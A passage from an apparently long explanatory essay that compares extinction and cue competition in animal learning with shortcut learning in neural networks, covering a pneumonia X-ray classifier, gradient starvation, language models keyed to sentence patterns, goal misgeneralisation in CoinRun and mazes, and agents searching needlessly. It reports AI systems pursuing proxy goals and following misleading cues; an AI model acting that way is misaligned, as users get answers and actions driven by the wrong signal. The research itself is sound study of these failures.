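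This is probably not the full explanation, because Bouton and King found no sign that the second box had become a safety signal, which would also reduce fear of other cues. Bouton compared an extinguished cue to a word with two meanings. The tone has meant both "shock" and "no shock", and the surroundings determine which meaning the animal recalls. In his view, the "no shock" meaning depends more on the surroundings. This idea also fits spontaneous recovery if time counts as part of the surroundings, because the animal is no longer in the period when extinction took place.

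#### Return after an unsignalled event

In 1975, Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth extinguished rats' fear of a tone and then gave the rats shocks without the tone. The next day, the rats feared the tone again, an effect called reinstatement. Bouton and Robert Bolles found in 1979 that the shocks restored fear only if the rats received them in the place where the tone was later tested. The shocks seem to make the rat expect danger in that place again, which leads it to recall that the tone once signaled shock. They do not simply refresh the rat's memory of what a shock is like, because shocks in another box had little effect.

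Ordinary extinction usually leaves the old memory in place, so most researchers regard it mainly as new learning that competes with the old. But extinction can sometimes weaken the old memory itself, as it apparently did in an experiment by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, in which mice kept getting sugar after another tone.

Sign-tracking may also resist extinction more than goal-tracking does. Morrison and colleagues cite two studies in which it was much more resistant. A rat may still find the lever attractive after learning from the empty cup that food no longer comes.

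### What this implies for exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face something they fear until they fear it less. Its history is closely tied to extinction. Lewon and Domjan recount that Mary Cover Jones used procedures similar to extinction to reduce children's fears in the 1920s, and that later therapists developed these into systematic desensitisation and other treatments.

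If exposure leaves the old fear in memory, a patient can improve during treatment and still become frightened later. This doesn't necessarily mean the treatment failed. Quirk's rats lost their fear faster the second time, which suggests that a few more sessions may be enough to reduce the fear again.

Renewal suggests that patients should practise in several places, especially those where they need to be unafraid. In 2002, Jayson Mystkowski, Michelle Craske and a colleague found that people treated for a fear of spiders in one setting were more afraid a week later if the researchers tested them in a different one. In 2013, Youssef Shiban and colleagues treated the same fear in virtual reality. People who had met the spider in several virtual settings were less afraid when they later met it in a new one than those who had met it in only one.

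Reinstatement may be a reason to prepare patients for setbacks. Someone who has stopped fearing dogs might fear them again after a painful fall in the park, even if no dog was near. This comparison is based mainly on shock experiments, and an ordinary accident differs in many ways from a shock given to a rat.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that anything that makes a patient feel safe during exposure, such as a bottle of tranquillisers in a pocket, can prevent the fear from being unlearned. If a feared lift has a strength of 1 and the bottle has a strength of −1, they sum to 0 and the patient expects nothing bad to happen. Nothing does, so the prediction error is 0 and the patient learns nothing about the lift. Without the bottle, the fear would be as strong as before. Rescorla found such protection from extinction in animals, but clinical studies have had mixed results on how much safety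 aids interfere with exposure. The aids may also help people begin a treatment they would otherwise refuse.

### Three causes of failure

These failures look alike because in each one an animal keeps responding to a cue without benefit. But the animal makes a different mistake in each, so different things could correct them.

| Cause | What is wrong | Example | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
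| Behaviour directed at the cue | The cue still predicts a valuable event, but acting on the cue delays or cancels it | Pigs rooting their coins; pigeons pecking under an omission schedule | Keeping the cue out of reach, or providing something harmless to act on |
| Stale value | The cue still predicts the event, but the animal responds as if the event were worth what it used to be | Rats pressing a lever that signals sugar they now refuse to drink | Meeting the cue and the changed event together |
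| Broken correlation | The event no longer follows the cue, at least in this place | Rats fearing a tone after the shocks have stopped | Meeting the cue without the event, in the places where it matters |

More of the same experience helps least when an animal directs its behaviour at the cue, because every reward it still obtains strengthens the cue. The Brelands, for example, trained chickens to make a toy bat hit a small ball, and rewarded them with food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage that separated the birds from the playing field, the chickens chased the ball and pecked it in every direction, although they had never been able to reach it before. The chasing never earned food, but it persisted until the Brelands put the cage back.

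A response can also have more than one cause, and more than one of them can be out of date. In the final test by Morrison and colleagues, rats pressed a lever that had signalled a sugar solution, although they no longer wanted the solution and none came during the session. Restoring it would have made the lever a reliable signal again, but the rats would still have been pressing for something they refused to drink.

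## Do trained neural networks choose shortcuts as animals choose cues?

A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, can rely on a feature that stops predicting the right answer once people put the network to use. But it can't lose a reward by pecking or biting a cue, as an animal can, because its answers don't affect the inputs it receives.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual tests but fail in conditions unlike training. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but did no better than guessing once position no longer went with shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by the objects' position, and nothing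 in the training pictures showed that shape was the feature that mattered.

Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers want the network to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the network is meant to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if it is meant to classify them by where they live.

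### Pneumonia and the hospital

Medical images provide a well-documented case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the two training hospitals combined, but 0.815 on scans from an Indiana hospital system not used in training.

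Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH scans (1.2 per cent). Ranking scans by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of scans from the two training hospitals, partly from a metal token that technicians place beside the patient.

Information about which hospital a scan came from doesn't help rank scans within a single hospital. The first network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, much like its result in Indiana, so a large part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital, to test whether telling hospitals apart also made networks worse at reading scans from elsewhere.

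| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The difference between the two rates is the contingency between hospital and disease. As this difference grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate, the networks did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. Rescorla's rats likewise feared a tone more when it raised the chance of shock more. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia, but all four training sets with unequal rates gave lower figures there than the set with equal rates.

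### Overshadowing in a linear network

The simplest network shows why a shortcut can win even when the intended feature predicts the answer just as well. Let the correct answer *t* be 1 or −1. The intended feature equals *t* and the shortcut equals 2*t*, so both predict the answer perfectly but the shortcut is twice as large. The output is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where *x*₁ is the intended feature and *x*₂ the shortcut. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on the squared error adjusts them by the delta rule. As with the earlier inputs of 2 and 1, the larger feature contributes four times as much to the output. With *η* = 0.1 and *t* = 1, training goes like this:

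| After step | From the intended feature | From the shortcut | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| End of training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The intended feature ends up contributing 1/5 of the output and the shortcut 4/5. If the shortcut later reverses, so that it equals −2 when the answer is 1, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. If the network had trained on the intended feature alone, that feature would have supplied the whole output. This is overshadowing under the delta rule, and the split is the same as the one between the loud noise and the dim light.

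A network that gave the shortcut no weight (*w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0) would also have made no errors in training, but gradient descent from zero weights reaches the solution that relies more on the larger feature.

Exceptions in the training data change the result, but slowly. Suppose the shortcut is reversed in 5 per cent of examples, and each training step averages over all examples. Only the network that ignores the shortcut makes no errors, so training eventually produces that network. But after 10 steps the output for a reversed example with *t* = 1 is still −0.36, and it becomes positive only at step 30. If training stops before then, the network gets every reversed example wrong.

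### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Classifiers usually minimise a different error, called cross-entropy or logistic loss. With two categories, the error on one example is log(1 + e^−*m*). The margin *m* is the output multiplied by the correct answer, so it is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^*m*)

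Under logistic loss, the factor that scales an example's effect on the weights is 0.5 when its margin is 0 and about 0.007 when its margin is 5. Once a shortcut has raised the margin to 5, the example changes the weights about 75 times less than it did at 0, so the network learns little from the example's other features.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to *j*:

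d*zⱼ*/d(*sᵢ*²) < 0

Here *zⱼ* is the response to feature *j* and *sᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under simplifying assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, there are two categories, and the features overlap slightly in the examples.

The paper also tests ordinary networks on separating coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training, but only 10 per cent in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7 per cent. Adding a penalty for large outputs, called spectral decoupling, raised the score to 68.4 per cent. The penalty keeps margins small so that examples continue to affect the weights. The network still used colour, but it had also learned the shapes, which now had more influence on its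 answers.

The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that recognised every digit would have been right only 75 per cent of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so the ordinary network's preference for it can be explained without starvation. The researchers had also tuned the methods on the test conditions, which is possible only when someone knows how the shortcut will fail.

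### A proof for a two-layer network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a simple shortcut can suppress a harder feature even if the shortcut is less reliable. Each input consists of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct answer is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither number alone predicts the answer, so the network has to use them together, as Rescorla's pigeons did with red and stripes. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the correct answer except in a share *λ* of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

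The network has one hidden layer of *p* neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts both layers together by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a new batch of *m* examples at every step. The proof describes what happens as *d* grows, and *a* ≪ *b* means that *a* becomes negligible compared with *b*. For a large enough constant *C*, it assumes:

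- a learning rate *η* with log(*d*)·*d*^(−*C*) ≪ *η* ≪ 1/log³(*d*)
- a width *p* with log⁵(*d*) ≪ *p* ≪ *d*^*C*
- a size *θ* of the initial weights with *d*^(−*C*/2) ≪ *θ* ≪ 1/log^(5*C*)(*d*)
- a batch size *m* ≫ *d*·log⁶(*d*)/*θ*²
- a share of exceptions *λ* ≪ 1/log(*d*)

Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*), the trained network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − *d*^(−*C*) of the examples that fit the shortcut and at most a fraction *d*^(−*C*) of the exceptions. As *d* grows, these fractions approach 1 and 0. Training takes on the order of log(*d*)/*η* steps if *θ* shrinks like a power of 1/*d*, and fewer by a factor of log log(*d*) if *θ* shrinks only like a power of 1/log(*d*). Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that such a network can learn XOR in about log(*d*)/*η* steps when there is no shortcut.

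At first, the network's responses to the shortcut and to the true rule, XOR, both grow exponentially, and neither suppresses the other. But the shortcut has a head start of roughly √*d*, ignoring logarithms. Once it dominates, the examples that fit it have large margins and hardly change the weights. The exceptions still change them, but are too rare to build up the response to XOR. All the numbers have the same size, so the shortcut wins because it is simple, whereas in the linear example it won because it was large.

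The theorem covers only extreme correlations, because the share of exceptions must shrink to zero as *d* grows. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough fixed share, some neurons eventually learned XOR, while others kept responding to the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single neuron, a response to XOR that starts at 0.01 takes about 4.7 times as long to overtake the shortcut when 1 per cent of examples are exceptions as when 10 per cent are. They leave a full proof for this case open.

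### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of the model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as a place and its country. Facts from one subject area always came in the same sentence pattern. The wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", gave no hint of the subject.

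The researchers then changed the words, or used a pattern from a different subject area, and checked whether the model still completed the pair correctly. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion adjustable numbers:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
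| Random words of the same grammatical type | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference when the usual pattern was kept. Moving the same pair into another subject's pattern more than halved the score, and the smallest model showed a drop of about the same size. The pattern had become part of what triggered the answer, but it was not enough by itself, since random words in the usual pattern rarely produced the answer. The paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment.

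Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in data that developers use. When classifying short messages as positive or negative, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with synonyms in familiar patterns and 0.48 in other patterns. But a pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording, and sorting patterns this way would produce some gap by itself. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, a result Shaib and colleagues call speculative because they could not confirm what the model had trained on. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering.

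*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) does test such models, on the task of rating image quality. Some models were trained on data in which cues predicted the human ratings. Control models were trained with the same cues, but these were unrelated to the ratings, just as the tones were unrelated to the shocks in Rescorla's random-shock group. For two kinds of cue that stated the quality outright, reversing the cue lowered the correlation between people's rankings and those of the models trained on predictive cues from 0.881 to −0.027 and from 0.878 to −0.011. The control models' correlations changed by less than 0.01. The untrained models had already responded to these cues, so training with unrelated cues had largely removed that response.

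Models can also follow a cue that their latest training never paired with anything, such as a statement in the prompt that a famous professor favours a wrong answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested already followed such cues in plain text, before any training as assistants. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, was enough to make a model follow them in a chat too. Fixed pairings in recent training, as in the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, are therefore only one source of cue-following.

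### Making the intended feature pay

One remedy makes rare examples count more in training. In the linear example with 5 per cent exceptions, suppose the exceptions together count as much as all the other examples. The cases where the shortcut is wrong then count as much as those where it is right, so its weight stays at zero. After 10 steps, the output for a reversed example is 0.65 instead of −0.36.

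*Gradient Starvation* compares such methods on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men.

| Training method | Correct overall | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group DRO, which aims at the lowest error in the worst group | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Group DRO helps the rare group most but requires a label showing which group each photograph belongs to. In most practical tasks, nobody has recorded these labels or even suspects the shortcut. Another method, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels. It trains a first network briefly and treats the examples that network gets wrong as the rare group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network must train long enough to rely mainly on the shortcut, or its mistakes won't identify the right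 examples.

Weighting the exceptions cannot help when there are none, as with the stars and moons. *Navigating Shortcuts* warns that if there are only a few, a very large network may memorise each one instead of learning the intended feature.

A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer, on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. This changes which features the output relies on but doesn't add new ones, so it works only if the earlier layers have also learned the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger share of exceptions support that assumption, since separate groups of neurons came to respond to the shortcut and to XOR. Under the conditions of their theorem, however, the network has hardly learned XOR at all, so a retrained last layer would have almost no XOR signal to use.

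Counterfactual examples add the missing information to the data. An editor changes the intended feature and the correct answer but leaves everything else the same, for example by turning a red 3 into a red 8. In the linear case, suppose the original example has an intended feature of 1, a shortcut feature of 2 and the answer 1. Its edited partner has an intended feature of −1, the same shortcut feature of 2 and the answer −1. On the first training step, the two examples push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions by the same amount, so only the intended feature's weight grows.

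This works for features that the editor thought to hold constant. Someone unaware of the grammar shortcut could write new questions that preserve the link between pattern and subject. The edits can also introduce a new shortcut. If editors reverse the meaning of film reviews mostly by adding "not", a network may learn to rely on that word. A related method trains language models to answer the same way with and without a cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models trained this way follow cues less but do not learn which ones they should follow.

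### How far the comparison holds

If networks choose features as animals choose cues, how noticeable a feature is and what the network already predicts should both matter. There is good evidence that noticeability matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a feature predicted the answer independently of how easily a network could extract it (its availability). Networks could rely on a more available feature even if it was the worse predictor. In images, the size and colour of the background affected how readily networks used it as a shortcut.

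Which cues are available depends on the network, just as which cues are salient depends on the species. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, would not have learned the positions of the stars and moons. Some cues also become linked to one response more easily than to another. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents learned to search the web needlessly when a cue appeared, but a similar cue hardly made them run code needlessly. This is probably because the agents had improved at the search task during training but barely at the mathematics task where the code cue appeared. The readiness of rats to connect tastes with illness looks similar but probably has a different cause.

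#### Blocking without a first phase

Blocking requires one cue to predict the event before the second cue is introduced. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so both features are present from the start and the proper comparison is with overshadowing. But a network can still learn one feature before the other. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, the shortcut comes to predict most answers early in training, which leaves little error from which to learn XOR. This resembles blocking, except that the order arises because the network learns the easier feature faster, whereas Kamin set the order himself by presenting the noise first.

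Many networks are trained in two phases, a long general one and a shorter one for a particular task. In the linear example, a network trained first on the shortcut alone would reach *w*₂ = 1/2 and an output of 1. If the intended feature were then added, the error would already be zero, so the new feature would gain no weight. A fair test in real networks would need the control that Maes and colleagues recommended for rats, with equal early training on a different feature. *Many Biases, One Circuit* shows that earlier training affects which cues a model follows, but it does not include this comparison.

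#### No needs and no consequences

Devaluation has no counterpart in a classifier. A rat can lose its taste for sugar while its knowledge of the cue stays the same, but a pneumonia classifier attaches no value to pneumonia that researchers could reduce. Retraining the network on altered labels would change the answer it has learned, not how much it values that answer. Researchers therefore cannot use experiments like Holland and Rescorla's to determine whether a feature activates a representation of the category or leads directly to the answer.

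Of the three causes of failure in animals, only a broken correlation between the cue and the event applies to a classifier. The classifier's answer cannot cancel the event, and the event has no value that could change.

#### Features that the network has to build

The Rescorla–Wagner rule starts from a fixed list of cues and calculates how strong each becomes. A deep network also learns the features themselves, as combinations of the raw input. Competition can therefore leave a network with a weak connection to a feature, or keep it from learning the feature at all.

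Overshadowing in animals usually involves cues they can already perceive. The rats in Maes and colleagues' study, for example, soon learned about the overshadowed light once the light alone was paired with food. Retraining the last layer could help a network with a weak connection recover in a similar way. But a network that never learned to compare the first two numbers would have to build that ability in its earlier layers, which requires examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

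## Do trained agents come to pursue the cue instead of the goal?

An agent can fail in more elaborate ways than a classifier because its actions affect what it encounters next. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran to the end without collecting it. The agent could still clear the obstacles, but it used that skill to reach a place that no longer held the reward.

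This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. CoinRun's reward was correct, because the agent got it only for reaching the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so running to the coin also meant running to the end, just as the smell of the paint always went with its colour in the rats' maze.

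### When training leaves the proxy unpunished

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to prevent the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines training in which such levels are rarer. In these levels, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the true goal, while in all other levels the best behaviour for the proxy goal is also best for the true one.

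Let *α* be the share of telling levels in training, and let the total reward in a level run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within *ε* of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

*α* ≤ *ε*

then at least one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in a telling level, so its average loss is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.01 and *ε* = 0.02, it passes. If all the levels it meets after training are telling ones, and it loses 0.8 in each, its average loss rises from less than 0.01 to 0.8.

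The theorem shows that training can end at such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, which the theorem does not cover.

#### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is how far the agent falls short in a particular level:

regret = best possible reward in the level − reward the agent can expect

A second program, called the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a simulated mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary will favour levels with the cheese somewhere else. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the agent's highest regret as low as possible.

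If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within *ε* of this ideal therefore has at most *ε* regret in any level the adversary could have chosen, however rare that level was in the original training data. The guarantee is somewhat weaker if part of the level is hidden.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. They compared it with ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture.

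| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of telling levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner maze, every version of the regret method led the mouse to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were telling. The strongest version could edit levels and was given the highest possible reward for each. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of telling levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

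Outside simple mazes, nobody knows the best possible reward, so a practical version of the method estimates it from the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that level. This worked badly with keys and chests. The levels that distinguish the goal from the cue had few chests, so the agent seldom did well in them by chance and the estimate was too low. The adversary therefore greatly underestimated regret in those levels. With this estimate, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

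Unlike group DRO, the adversary doesn't need anyone to label the rare cases or suspect the proxy, because it can identify the levels that matter by their high regret. But the random mixture or the adversary's edits must be able to produce those levels, and the reward must be correct in them.

### What agents keep from earlier training

Many agents go through several stages of training with different goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the earlier goals. Their agents saw small mazes from above, and they earned 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, and the maze changed every time.

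Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object. Another 190 agents had a worthless second object in the maze for at least part of their training, making 298 in total.

Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that no goal had ever had. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between these objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To check, the researchers gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that

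P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the object that the agent reached more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This shows that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but not how well anyone could predict them from its training.

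#### Some features count for more

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. The agent trained on a red diamond was an exception, strongly preferring red objects and showing little preference for diamonds. Both features of each goal had predicted the reward perfectly, so this is the kind of overshadowing Pavlov described. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

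The preference for shape probably comes from Brown and Young's use of a convolutional network, since earlier studies had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of another that the agent had never encountered as a goal, which suggests that the network only partly distinguished the two.

#### Early goals persist

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. The second stage had neither rewarded nor punished it for doing so.

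When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also hindered learning about the second. Agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained on a red cross alone. This may be because an agent that already goes to anything red will reach the red cross without learning about its shape. This explanation fits the training records, in which agents usually did worse for a time when the goal changed, but some did not if the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

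This comes close to a test of blocking in a network. Brown and Young also compared these agents with others whose first goal shared no features with the second. All had equal early training, the control that Maes and colleagues recommended for rats. The unshared feature of the second goal ended up with much less value when training on the first goal had already made the other feature valuable. These comparisons use only the 108 agents that trained without a second object in the maze.

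### A rule for adding up the stages

Brown and Young summarise each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million in its network. They note in an appendix that the resulting model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and, like it, predicts blocking and overshadowing.

An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises this sum until it reaches a target. If *w* is the list of ten numbers, the result of a complete stage is approximately

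new *w* = old *w* + [(1/*τ* − *φ*·*S* old *w*) / ‖*Sᵀφ*‖²] *Sᵀφ*

Here *φ* marks the two features that the object has, and *S* is a table of how salient the features are and how much the network confuses them. The target is 1/*τ*, and *φ*·*S* old *w* is the object's value before the stage begins. The lists *w* that give the object its target value form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on that surface, which is called a projection.

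If all features are equally salient, with no confusion between them, and the target is 1, the formula reduces to

new value of each feature present = old value + (1 − old value of the object) / 2

Suppose all values start at 0. The value of a red cross has to reach 1, so red and cross gain 0.5 each. Training then switches to a red diamond, which is already worth 0.5 because it is red. It needs another 0.5 to reach 1, so red and diamond gain 0.25 each.

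| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cross keeps its value because the rule, like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, changes only the values of features that are present. The diamond gets half the value it would have reached from scratch. Blocking is only partial because red had earned just half of the first object's value. Kamin's noise, by contrast, had preceded shock by itself, so it could account for nearly all of the shock.

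The red cross is now worth 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the red diamond is worth 1. According to the choice formula, the agent will go to the red cross first about 56 per cent of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the red diamond.

Unequal saliences change the split. With the table *S* that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, and all values starting at 0, training on a red cross gives about 67 per cent of the value to the cross shape and 33 per cent to red. With a red diamond, red gets about 56 per cent and the diamond shape gets 44. This matches the difference between the two agents described above.

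#### How much does the order matter?

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with a model that ignores the order of the stages and another that uses only the last stage. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so 0 would be perfect.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Error for all agents | Error for two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only |
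|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order | 87.1% | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | – | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The earlier stage clearly matters, since the model that leaves it out does much worse, but whether it came first matters less. The worked example shows why the two best models are hard to tell apart. If the agent trained on both objects together, the same rule would give red a value of 0.67 and each shape 0.33. Red is the most valuable feature either way, and only the values of the shapes differ much. In the actual agents, reversing the order of the stages had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

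The percentages exclude near-ties. When the researchers also excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object, the full model predicted 79.0 per cent of choices correctly and the model without order predicted 78.6 per cent.

Brown and Young trained each agent once, from one random starting point. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, and having so many does make the averages more trustworthy than any single case. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning method, and were trained for at most two stages. We don't know whether such a simple rule would describe larger systems.

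### Needless searches

Language models can also act as agents, for example by deciding when to search the web or run a program. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where searching the web helps, and 500 math problems, where running code helps. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer.

In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind. The cues for factual questions were a label that looked like a web index entry, a reference tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. The cues for mathematical problems looked like parts of a computer program. None of the cues contained information about whether a question needed the tool.

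To test the cue's effect, the researchers gave the trained model each math problem with and without it. Some were new problems of the kind the model had trained on, and others were easier school problems from a different collection. Searching the web should not have helped with either kind.

| Cue in the factual questions during training | Increase in searches, school problems | Increase in searches, harder problems |
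|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 39.2 points | 19.9 points |
| Reference tag | 20.1 points | 7.7 points |
| Answer-format instruction | 9.5 points | 21.7 points |

The web-index label raised the search rate on school problems from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. In models trained without any cue, adding one raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the label alone did not cause the larger increase.

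During training, the cue came only with questions for which searching helped, so the model never lost anything by searching when it saw the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same situation, in which no training levels distinguish the proxy from the goal. Even in the test, the habit could be hard to notice from the answers, since the model solved 83.0 per cent of the school problems with the web-index label and 84.4 per cent without it.

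The increase also depended on how strongly the cue was associated with searching in training. With the answer-format instruction, the increase on harder problems was 11.7 points when 80 per cent of the cued training examples went with searching, but zero at 70 per cent. In Rescorla's rats, fear changed more gradually with contingency. There was only one training run at each level, so the apparent threshold may not be real.

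#### Does the cue have to suit the action?

Cues that looked like code had no clear effect when they accompanied the mathematical problems. They increased needless code on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points for a model trained without the cue. But the model had hardly improved at mathematics. Its score stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent, while its score on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75. The researchers then swapped the cues to test whether the lack of improvement or the content of the cues explained the result. Search-like cues in the mathematical problems still did not lead to needless code. Code-like cues in the factual questions, where the model did learn to search, increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A cue apparently comes to trigger an action only if the model has learned that action well, and does so much more easily if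 the cue and the action are already related.

The paper makes no comparison with animals, but this resembles Garcia and Koelling's finding that the cue that worked better for illness in rats worked worse for pain. The results with tools do not yet show such a reversal. Search-like cues worked with searching and code-like cues hardly did, but neither kind worked with code, so the code-like cues might simply be weaker. Testing for a reversal would require training a model that actually learns to use code, then trying both kinds of cue on it.

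The model's preference may come from the text it has read, where references and looking things up often occur together. If so, training would only have to strengthen that link.

#### A penalty for needless searches

In another set of runs, a second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, with a penalty of half a point for each unnecessary use. The cue then increased searches by at most 0.3 points, and the share of correct answers did not fall overall. These runs began from the same original model as the others, so they show that the penalty can stop the habit from forming, but not whether it would remove the habit from a model that already had it.

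The penalty applies to the decision to use a tool, so nobody has to know which cue prompted it. It depends on a judge who can tell when a tool is needed, which is easy when an agent searches the web to do a sum and harder for many other tasks.

### Behaviour that returns with its context

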